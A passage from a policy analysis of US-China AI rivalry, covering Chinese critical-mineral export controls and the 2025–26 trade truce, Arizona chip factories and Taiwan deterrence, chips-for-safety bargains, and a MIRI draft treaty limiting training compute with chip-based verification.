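Beijing has also refused to become dependent on American chips. Nvidia's chief executive estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion a year. Washington has since allowed sales of a much better chip than the H20, but Nvidia's best reported quarter of H200-class sales was $2.4 billion, an annual rate of less than a fifth of his estimate. Judging by the applications, Chinese companies want the chips, but their government seems to prefer a shortage now to American leverage later. Unless the government changes its mind, selling more chips on ordinary commercial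 terms will probably produce neither the revenue nor the leverage that supporters expect.

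## Chinese controls on critical minerals and the trade truce

China can also threaten to restrict supplies. Since 2023 it has required export licences for gallium, germanium, rare earths and several other materials that the chip industry uses. In October 2025 it suspended its broadest controls in exchange for the US suspending one of its own. That exchange is the best evidence so far on whether supply threats can restrain both governments.

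### What China controls

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. China does 70% of the mining, 90% of the separation and processing, and 93% of the magnet-making, according to Evenett's *Divide and Rule?* (2026). China also produces 99% of the world's new supply of gallium, according to Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, published in May 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

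| Material | Uses in chipmaking and data centres | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Efficient power chips; some lasers for optical links | 99% of new production |
| Germanium | Cores of optical fibres | Largest refiner |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in precision motors | Nearly all refining |
| Yttrium | Coatings inside the machines that etch wafers | Main source |
| Synthetic diamond | Cutting and polishing wafers | Largest producer |

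An AI processor contains almost none of these materials, but the machines that make it and the power supplies and cables around it depend on them. A chip factory that already has its machines can therefore run without new supplies until parts wear out, whereas a carmaker needs new magnets for every car. When China restricted rare earths in April 2025, some manufacturers had about a week's stock of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan. China's minerals probably give it leverage over American AI policy mainly because a shortage would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers.

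Carrying out the threat would also cost China little. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, which would cost less than $2 billion even at the record price of $1,850 a kilogram. American chip companies would lose far more in sales from a complete break with China.

### How the licences work

A Chinese exporter applies to the commerce ministry for a licence, naming the foreign customer and the intended use. The ministry can approve the application, refuse it or leave it pending. Since December 2025 it has also issued "general licences". According to Evenett, these last a year, set a volume for each customer and favour established buyers. The volume limit makes it harder for customers to stockpile.

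Beijing also learns from the applications which foreign companies need which materials, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". Guests on Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describe the licensing regime as a surveillance system that lets Beijing raise or lower the pressure at will.

When China delays export permits, Washington can't easily tell whether it is breaking its promise or processing applications slowly, which is a serious weakness in any bargain over supplies. AXT, a company that makes gallium arsenide wafers, reported that it had received no permits to export them to the United States, even after China suspended its ban. Hart and Funaiole suggest that the ministry may have a backlog, may worry about military uses, or may want to help Chinese manufacturers or keep bargaining power.

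### From the first licences to the Busan truce

China's mineral controls have usually followed new American tariffs or technology restrictions, as Teer (2026) notes in *Dismantling China’s Supply-Chain Weapon*.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wider chip controls | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Tighter controls on chipmaking machines | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US |
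| April 2025 | New tariffs | Licences for several rare earths and their magnets |
| May 2025 | Guidance against Huawei's AI chips, then limits on design software | Halt to rare earth exports |
| September–October 2025 | Ownership rule, then the threat of a 100% tariff | Wide regime covering foreign-made goods |
| October–November 2025 | Suspension of the ownership rule | Suspension of the wide regime and the 2024 ban |
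| June 2026 | More names on a list of alleged Chinese military companies | Export controls on ten American firms |
| November 2026 | Rule on overseas data centres | Suspensions extended into January 2027 |

Export restrictions can spread quickly, as they did in May 2025. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China stopped rare earth exports to every country, including those outside the dispute. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and even ethane, which manufacturers use to make plastics.

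The rules China announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. A company anywhere in the world would have needed Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the magnet's value, or if its maker had used Chinese processing technology. The rules would have controlled foreign-made goods, including American ones, much as American export controls do. Evenett cites an assessment that they could have covered a processor made in an American factory and sent to an American laboratory. The ministry planned to refuse most applications for military use and to judge those involving chips case by case.

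Trump and Xi met near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China agreed to suspend the October regime for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend the ownership rule, which would have added thousands of Chinese firms to its trade blacklist. The White House said China's general licences meant the "de facto removal" of all controls imposed since 2023, but Beijing never announced this and kept its licensing rules from 2023 and April 2025. The White House dropped the claim after the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*.

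### The truce after Shenzhen

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the two-month extension in September, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the pause on its October controls to the same date. The American ownership rule should be on hold until then too, since it was part of the same deal.

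The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony has a separate end date. On 24 November, China extended it to 27 January but kept a ban on exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the truce or rare earths. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that any further extension of the truce will probably wait until the leaders meet in Miami in December. If they reach no agreement then, the widest controls on both sides could return within weeks.

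### How hard the controls hit

The price of gallium outside China more than tripled between the start of 2025 and April 2026, while the price inside China held steady. China's exports of unprocessed gallium fell by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by May 2026, although China had suspended its ban on sales to America in November 2025.

The availability of gallium matters much more than its price. An American THAAD missile defence battery needs about 77 kilograms of gallium, which would cost roughly $142,000 even at the record price. The Pentagon can easily afford that, and data centre companies can afford more expensive power chips, but both depend on a supplier having gallium to sell.

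Figures for rare earths look contradictory until one separates finished magnets from the materials used to make them.

| Shipments to the United States | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets, November 2025 to April 2026 | Average for the same months in the previous four years | −9% |
| Magnets, 2026 up to July | Average for 2022–2024 | −20% |
| Magnets, August 2026 | August 2025 | −13% |
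| Mixed and alloyed rare earth metals, November 2025 to April 2026 | Average for the same months in the previous four years | −60% |
| Rare earth imports, a year after Busan | Before the restrictions | Nearly −75% |

Evenett supplies the two six-month comparisons. The other magnet figures come from Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) and MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The last row comes from a CSIS analysis in Newsroom America's *U.S. Rare Earth Imports Still Nearly 75% Below Pre-Restriction Levels* (2026).

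American buyers could still get most of the finished magnets they used to buy, but much less of the material needed to make their own. The pattern was similar in Japan. Magnet shipments to Japan in the six months after Busan were 50% above their four-year average, but its imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026).

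That pattern fits Medeiros and Polk's (2025) argument that China uses export controls to deepen other countries' dependence as well as to retaliate. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, though. The European Union received about 1,000 kilograms of dysprosium metal in the six months after Busan, compared with an average of 12 before. Worldwide magnet exports also reached a record. Beijing seems to have chosen which countries to restrict supplies to, and the United States did worse than most despite signing the truce.

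Buyers have adapted slowly. China's share of American gallium imports fell from about 38% in 2022 to under 5% in 2025, but this overstates the shift away from Chinese gallium. Most of the replacement came from countries that recover gallium from chipmaking waste, and much of that gallium was therefore originally Chinese. Some Chinese suppliers also smuggled gallium out under false labels. Hart and Funaiole expect new gallium plants to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest, about four years after the first controls. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure to Chinese rare earths, forecasts that most alternative projects will reach scale only around 2035.

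Stockpiles could help sooner because the quantities are small. The United States has started a $12 billion mineral reserve called Project Vault, but it is trying to fill the reserve during a shortage, when large government purchases push prices up further.

### Whether the threats restrained Washington

The clearest case is the ownership rule. Washington had already issued it, China responded with its October controls, and Washington then suspended it. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) says the rare earth restrictions forced the suspension. Both governments acknowledged the exchange, so this evidence doesn't depend on anonymous officials.

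The delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, are weaker evidence. On 16 November Trump defended the delay by saying, "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China." *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports officials' claim that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had spent a year "undoing" efforts to hold the company accountable because he feared escalating the trade war. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Trump had asked Lutnick three times for further chip restrictions, and that Lutnick had resisted for the same reason.

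These accounts support one another, but they came out during a scandal in which the officials involved had reasons to blame or excuse Lutnick. Curi and Caputo also cite a New York Times report that a senior Commerce official stopped an investigation after Nvidia intervened, so lobbying may explain part of the delay. A "blow-up" could also have meant tariffs or cancelled soybean purchases rather than mineral controls. The case is decent evidence that fear of China slowed American enforcement, but much weaker evidence that minerals were the reason.

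Washington also went ahead with several measures during the truce. On 8 June it expanded its list of alleged Chinese military companies, and two weeks later China replied with controls on ten American firms, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply chain. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the controls largely symbolic for magnet exports but a threat to American independence from Chinese supplies. In November Washington issued the rule on overseas data centres. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", but Beijing extended the suspension of its gallium ban eight days after the rule was issued.

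A simple calculation could explain why Washington suspended one rule and issued another. A new control is worth issuing if its benefit to Washington exceeds the harm from Chinese retaliation multiplied by the chance of it. If retaliation would do 100 units of harm, a wide rule that brings 30 units of benefit isn't worth issuing when Washington thinks retaliation is 60% likely, because the expected harm is 60. A narrower rule that brings 10 is worth issuing if retaliation is only 5% likely, because the expected harm is 5. Supply threats could then prevent the largest measures but not smaller ones. Each measure that China left unanswered would also lower Washington's estimate of the danger and make the next one more tempting, until one of them provoked a much stronger response than expected.

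The evidence that American chip controls restrained Beijing is more mixed. China suspended its October regime after Trump threatened a 100% tariff, so fear of losing export sales may have mattered more than access to technology. But China asked for relief from the ownership rule in return, which suggests American technology controls still hurt. Beijing has also been careful about how much it gives up. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned its lesson and that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Fulfilling promises gradually protects China if Washington changes its mind, but it looks much like cheating to American buyers.

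### A balance of threats or a temporary truce

If supply threats have created a lasting balance, each government is likely to avoid its most damaging controls and expect the other to do the same. The suspensions on both sides fit this pattern. Beijing's muted response to the November chip rule does too, although Beijing may just be waiting for the Miami meeting.

The rest of the evidence fits a temporary truce better. China said it would use the pause to "study and refine" its October controls, and the US is paying for new mines, plants and stockpiles. China's targeting of MP Materials and USA Rare Earth suggests it also wants to slow that work. When a balance rests on mutual dependence, each side has a reason to reduce its own dependence and hinder the other's efforts to do the same, which partly undermines the balance.

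The truce can also weaken such efforts. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute told Kharon, a risk data company, that Europe's efforts to reduce its dependence slow whenever Western tensions with China ease. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, argues by contrast that China's leverage "peaks now and is already degrading" because alternative processing plants are starting up. But those plants are a long way from replacing China, and the later dates for rare earths seem more realistic than a quick end to dependence.

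This mutual dependence could therefore last many years, even if it is temporary. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and America may need Chinese heavy rare earths into the 2030s. If the forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 or 2028 are roughly right, both countries will still be vulnerable when the AI race becomes most dangerous. The more immediate risk is that a scandal, an election or a disputed shipment ends the truce before either country has ended its dependence on the other.

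On balance, supply threats have made both governments more careful about trade controls, but there is little sign of similar care about AI. The truce does not cover training runs, safety tests or superintelligence. If it worked perfectly, American data centres would get the gallium and magnets they need, Chinese firms would face fewer restrictions, and both countries could build AI faster.

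## Guaranteed supply: home factories, Taiwan and conditional access

The trade truce leaves each country exposed to a cut-off and depends on neither side wanting to start one. A guarantee of supply would go further. A country can guarantee its own supply by making chips at home, which makes it less vulnerable because a crisis abroad can't stop deliveries. It can also guarantee a rival's supply in return for commitments on AI safety, which keeps the rival dependent and lets the country try to use that dependence as leverage.

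### How far the American factories have got

Hendrycks and colleagues want advanced chip factories in the United States mainly because of Taiwan. They write that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade. They expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China spends as much on its chip industry each year as the US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided in total. They recommend subsidies to cover the extra cost of building in the United States.

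TSMC is building the most important of these factories in Phoenix, Arizona. AMD, one of its main customers, joined it there on 4 December for the start of work on another (AMD, 2026). President Trump put TSMC's investment at $365 billion, but the company corrected this to $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The dates below also draw on Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

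| Phoenix plant | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First factory (4-nanometre chips) | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second factory (3-nanometre) | Installing machines; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory (2-nanometre and newer) | Machines due in September 2027; production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth factory | Site preparation |
| Fifth factory | Ground broken on 4 December; no production date |
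| First packaging plant | Early construction |

The first Arizona factory works well. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the factory's share of working chips is close to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the factory this year.

Packaging, the step that joins logic to memory, is a bigger gap, because for now most AI dies made in Phoenix must be sent to Asia for it. Two packaging plants in Arizona are reportedly due to open in 2028 (Electronics360, *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs*, 2026). TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging there (Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026). Even with that added capacity, most of the memory will still come from South Korea.

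Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. TSMC expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3–4 points in the next few years. If quarterly revenue stayed at the roughly $53 billion that TSMC forecast for the fourth quarter, 3–4 points would come to $6–9 billion a year. American companies could easily pay that premium, since they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

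Taiwan is adding chip capacity too fast for Arizona to catch up soon. Taiwan still makes about 90% of advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. TSMC plans 13 new factories and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. In July Trump reportedly predicted that America's share of chips would reach 50%. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that America could never match the number of plants Taiwan was building, as TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) reports.

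The Trump administration has a narrower stated goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from American factories by the end of Trump's term. Taiwanese officials have called a 40% shift of capacity to America "impossible", but America could meet 40% of its own demand without moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity. The website Live in the Future cites TSMC guidance that about 30% of the company's output at 2 nanometres and below will eventually be made in America. If that is right, about 70% of TSMC's newest chips would still come from elsewhere, mostly Taiwan, even after the Arizona complex is finished.

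### What a partial home supply is worth in a crisis

Suppose America relies entirely on Taiwanese chips and a war stops all chip production in Taiwan. By the earlier formula for a cut-off, after 18 months America would have 25% of the computing power it had expected if home factories replaced none of the lost deliveries, 33% if they replaced 10%, and 55% if they replaced 40%. Without packaging and memory, the Phoenix factories would replace very little.

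Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an invasion of Taiwan could give China a decisive advantage in AI, but gaining that advantage would probably take years. By the estimates used earlier, the world outside China will have at least 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and China about 3 million. Even if all production outside China then stopped, and Chinese production doubled every year from 900,000 in 2026, China would not catch up until early 2031. These assumptions favour China, because Samsung, Intel and the Phoenix factories would keep working, and Chinese factories rely on foreign parts.

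Home factories are therefore good insurance for a rivalry that lasts into the 2030s. They would protect supply much less if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 or 2028, because most of the Arizona plants will open too late.

### Whether Taiwan's chips deter a war or invite one

Many people in Taiwan and abroad call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* sets out the argument that Taiwan's allies need its chips so badly that they would have to defend it. Another argument is that China needs the chips too and would not risk destroying the factories. Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* uses the phrase for this dependence.

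The same concentration could make Taiwan a target. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) argues that this concentration gives rich countries a strong reason to prevent disruption, but also tempts states to coerce Taiwan or seize control of its output before someone else does. An attacker would more plausibly aim to deny America the chips than to use the factories itself, since they would soon need foreign parts, software and engineers.

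A rough condition shows when the chips would deter Beijing and when they would tempt it. Suppose a war that stopped Taiwanese production would cost China c and America a, and that Beijing values each unit of American loss at w units of its own. Considering chips alone, war is unattractive to Beijing as long as

c > w × a

If c is 50 and a is 100, the chips deter Beijing unless w is above 0.5. American export controls already deny China most of the advanced AI chips that TSMC makes, so China has less to lose. If that brings c down to 20, the chips stop deterring Beijing once w is above 0.2, and w could easily be higher than that for a government frightened of American AI.

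American factories and Chinese factories change this balance in different ways.

| Change | China's loss from a war | America's loss from a war | America's reason to defend Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips made in America | Same | Smaller | Weaker |
| More chips made in China | Smaller | Same | Same |

If American factories reduced a from 100 to 40, the threshold for w would rise from 0.2 back to 0.5. But if Chinese substitution then cut c from 20 to 5, the threshold would fall to about 0.13.

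American self-sufficiency could also make Washington less willing to fight for Taiwan. Suppose w is 0.3 and American intervention would inflict a loss of 200 units on China. Reducing a from 100 to 40 then lowers Beijing's gain from denying America the chips by 18 units. A fall of nine percentage points in the chance of intervention would lower Beijing's expected loss from attacking by the same amount. If the chance fell further, the new factories would make war more likely.

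It would probably fall by less. America supported Taiwan long before TSMC existed, partly because of its alliances with Japan and the Philippines. Beijing's claim to the island is also older than the chip industry, so chips are unlikely to be the main reason for war or peace. American factories therefore look mildly stabilising, provided Washington doesn't treat them as a reason to drop Taiwan. Chinese substitution, which American export controls have encouraged, looks mildly destabilising.

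The best time for China to attack Taiwan would depend on its aim. To deny chips to America, it would do best to attack before the Arizona plants open, but to limit its own losses, it would do better to wait until Chinese factories could replace Taiwan's. An attack, like any cut-off of new chips, would do little to stop a sudden American bid for superintelligence.

### Chips in return for safety commitments

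A guarantee to a rival starts from the opposite idea, that some dependence is useful. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposed the best-known version in 2024. Under the plan that O'Keefe (2024) sets out in *Chips for Peace*, member states would make three commitments:

- They would regulate their own frontier AI, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities before deployment and monitoring the companies that use the most computing power.
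- Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, through cheap access to models, reserved computing power, help with building local industries, or cash.
- They would jointly keep high-risk AI, and the chips needed to build it, away from states that stayed outside.

An international body would write the standards and could inspect members, and members could assess one another. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models. The threat is serious because, by O'Keefe's account, America and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value.

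O'Keefe puts those allies at the centre and leaves open whether China should join. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and notes a common criticism that such "clubs" of advanced states can divide the world into haves and have-nots. Beijing would probably say the same about an American-led club that decided who could buy chips.

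The Asia Society has published a more modest plan that includes China from the start. Triolo and Qian's *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition* calls for a permanent Board of Technology Stability, in which cabinet-level officials from both countries would work with technical experts. The board would regularly review export controls and discuss AI safety. For minerals, it could arrange mutual promises of civilian use, licences for trusted companies, and multi-year licences.

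| | Chips for Peace | Board of Technology Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Members | America and its allies first; perhaps China later | America and China |
| What a member gets | Chips, models and other benefits of AI | More predictable supplies |
| What it must do | Regulate frontier AI and help to exclude outsiders | Mainly promise civilian use |
| Penalty for a breach | Expulsion and loss of supply | No automatic penalty |

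Triolo and Qian want fewer sudden disruptions, and say the aim is "not to eliminate leverage". They don't propose to exchange chips or minerals for limits on AI. The board would make the existing truce steadier, but it would give neither country a new reason to develop AI more carefully. Triolo and Qian hoped the September summit would launch the board, but apparently it didn't. The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed there cover some of the same issues.

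America already attaches conditions to chip exports to some other countries. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that America keep helping the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia build data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking it in computing power. Those conditions protect the American lead and the security of the chips. An offer to China would need conditions on how China develops AI, which are harder to write and to check. O'Keefe concedes that it is still an open question what good safety standards would contain.

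### When keeping the bargain pays

Suppose that America supplies chips in return for a Chinese safety commitment, and that this supply is worth B a year to China. A violation would bring a one-off gain of G and end the supply from the following year. If China gives next year's benefit a weight of d, and the year after that d², a violation costs it dB + d²B + d³B and so on. This adds up to B × d/(1 − d), so keeping the bargain pays when

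G < B × d / (1 − d)

With d at 0.8, the limit is four years' benefit. It moves a good deal when the circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Largest gain from cheating that the bargain can withstand |
|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 9 years' benefit |
| d = 0.8 | 4 years |
| d = 0.5 | 1 year |
| d = 0.8, and the yearly benefit grows by 10% a year | 7.3 years |
| d = 0.8, and it shrinks by 20% a year | 1.8 years |
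| d = 0.8, and half of violations go undetected | 2 years |

Chinese chip production pushes the bargain towards the shrinking case, because imports are worth less to a country that can make its own.

The weight d reflects trust as well as patience. A leader who values next year at 95% of this year, but sees a one-in-five chance that Washington will end the deal anyway, has a d of 0.76 and a limit of about three years. If that chance is one in two, the limit is less than one year. American policy on chip sales has changed so often that Beijing could reasonably assume the one-in-two chance.

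A decisive lead in AI could be worth more than any such sum. Suppose supply is worth 10 a year to China and a decisive lead is worth 1,000. At d = 0.8 the limit is 40, so cheating is worthwhile if it has more than a 4% chance of producing the lead. The calculation leaves out the dangers of losing control of the AI and of sabotage or war, which would make cheating less attractive. It also leaves out the fear that America is cheating, which would make cheating more attractive.

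The bargain is weakest when leaders expect superintelligence soon, which is also when they are most tempted to break it. If they think each year brings a 50% chance of superintelligence, after which nobody will care about the chip trade, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the limit falls to eight months' benefit.

Guaranteed supply could support smaller commitments, such as rules on testing and reporting, fairly well, even if it can't stop a government that believes it is about to win. Skipping a safety test might bring a model to market a few months early, and hiding an accident might spare a company some embarrassment, but neither is likely to be worth losing several years of chip supply.

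### Instalments, stockpiles and broken promises

Delivering chips in instalments limits how many China can take before America responds to a broken promise. If 1.2 million chips arrive every January, China can take the whole year's supply and break its promise in February. With monthly deliveries, it can take only 100,000 before America responds. But after two years China has 2.4 million chips under either schedule, and stopping deliveries would not recover them. O'Keefe recognises the risk that a state could leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and models.

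The supplier could avoid this problem by renting out computing power instead, and perhaps also by building technical checks into the chips it delivers. The customer would then carry most of the risk, because the supplier could cut off its computing power even if it hadn't cheated.

Stockpiles protect the customer against this, but they weaken the bargain. If a country has two years' supply in store, the punishment for cheating starts two years later, and at d = 0.8 the limit falls from 4 years' benefit to about 2.6. Stockpiling is much more practical for minerals than for chips, because germanium keeps for decades in a warehouse, while an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as better ones appear. A mineral reserve would therefore let America worry less about Chinese threats, but China would find it hard to protect itself against American threats by stockpiling chips.

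Washington faces the same test as Beijing. If China's safety commitments are worth 5 a year to an American president with a d of 0.8, the president will keep supplying chips only while ending the supply is worth less than 20. A new president who cares less about AI safety, or more about keeping China behind, could easily decide differently. Licences that last several years would help a little, although the issuing government can usually revoke them. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, which would help more if America accepted them.

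A swap of chips for minerals might hold better than a one-way guarantee, because each country could respond to a broken promise by stopping its own deliveries. But if China replaced American chips before America replaced Chinese minerals, Beijing would have less reason to keep its side. Triolo and Qian think rare earth processing is much harder to replicate than chip technology, which has many suppliers and several routes to the same result. They are probably right about finished chips, but less so about the most advanced lithography machines.

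### The case against arming a rival

The best argument against guaranteed supply is that the chips supplied increase the temptation to cheat. In the example above, cheating is worthwhile once it has more than a 4% chance of producing a decisive lead. Suppose China's chance is 2% when the deal begins, and two years of deliveries raise it to 6%. China would keep the bargain at first, perhaps sincerely, and then have good reason to break it. Delivering the chips in instalments doesn't help, because the danger comes from the chips America has already supplied, which China could use for the project America most fears.

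The exchange is also unequal, because a government can abandon a safety pledge in a day and keep using the chips it received for years. If the pledge is too weak to prevent a loss of control, extra chips in China would make everyone less safe even if China kept its word. Extra chips in America would do the same, which is a reason to limit both countries' training runs before either gets more hardware.

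Supporters can answer that China will get computing power anyway, through its own factories, smuggling and rented data centres, and that America gets nothing in return. This is a good argument for offering access that America can withdraw, but a weaker one for shipping millions of chips. Access to American models for hospitals or factories would bring China real benefits with little effect on its ability to train its own frontier model. Chips intended only for running models are riskier than they seem, because an intelligence recursion would need huge numbers of them to run its AI researchers.

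Beijing might also decline, as it has largely done with the American chips already on offer. It would probably much prefer the machines to make its own chips, but supplying them would give away much of America's future leverage at once, apart from any control it kept over parts and servicing.

The offer also has a time limit. O'Keefe accepts that China would seriously weaken Chips for Peace if it built an independent supply chain and stayed outside the agreement. If China produces its own advanced lithography machines soon after 2030, a US guarantee of chips will be worth much to Beijing for perhaps five years.

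## Limits on AI training, checked through chips

A bargain over chips needs a promise that both sides can check, and a general promise to develop AI safely is hard to check. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Chips have serial numbers, and they use power and give off heat wherever they run. Algorithms are harder to track because they leave no such trace and anyone who has one can copy it in seconds.

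Inspectors could also follow chips from the factory. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Outsiders know who owns most AI chips but not where the chips are, so tracking each one from the plant to a data centre would fill a large gap.

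### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. The two countries would start as the only members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work.

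The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

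These limits are very low. The frontier run in the earlier example (1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) used 120 times the main cap, and even DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the cap. In the 2026 conference version of the proposal, Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better methods will make a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

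Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few private individuals. Within 120 days each country would hand over a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies could still own their chips. Factories that the technical body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

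Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips were doing. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, install cameras, and re-run some of the work that operators declared. They could also insist on slow cables between chips, which would prevent training but still allow operators to run finished models, because training with current methods needs much faster connections. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

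The draft also restricts research, because better methods could produce a more dangerous model within the same cap. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training, training spread over unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial.

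A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a "challenge inspection", with access to the site within 24 hours. Sanctions would usually come next, and sabotage or a military strike on the chips would be the last resort. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike.

A serious flaw in this procedure is that a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and the draft allows a member to act without the council's approval. But a government that can't get an inspection has to choose between guessing and sabotage, which is the problem the treaty was meant to solve. Taking away the accused country's vote would fix much of this.

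### How long it takes to reach the cap

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they really achieve (their utilisation), and the time. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), this gives

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 300 times MIRI's cap, which these chips would pass after seven hours.

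The largest cluster that an owner could leave unregistered has 16 chips. At the same speed and utilisation, it would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. The table uses their faster assumptions and shows when they expect authorities to have found clusters of each size.

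| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the search would finish at about the time a cheater could first reach the cap. The largest are so easy to spot that inspectors could arrive on the first day. The schedule also suggests that the 120-day deadline for the register is too optimistic for the smallest clusters.

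The limit on further training is easier to break. Sixteen H100s would reach the legal limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A small group could therefore take a strong open model and train it past the limit without having to register any chips.

### A cap on data-centre power

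In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger makes a much simpler proposal, that the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. He expects an intelligence recursion to need far more computing power, so even a crude limit could delay it considerably. Each country would declare its largest sites, account for its chips and admit inspectors, but satellites could do much of the checking.

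A power cap would slow the growth of computing power but would not limit what anyone does with the chips they already have. If 100,000 H100s need an estimated 130 megawatts, one gigawatt supports about 770,000, enough to finish the example frontier run in less than five days. Companies could also replace old chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency doubled every two years, a site with a fixed power supply would have four times the computing power after four years.

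An equal cap would not treat the two countries equally either. Because Huawei's systems need more energy, a gigawatt of them does only 40% as much work as a gigawatt of American ones. The cap would also take away China's advantage in electricity. Beijing would probably ask for more gigawatts or better chips.

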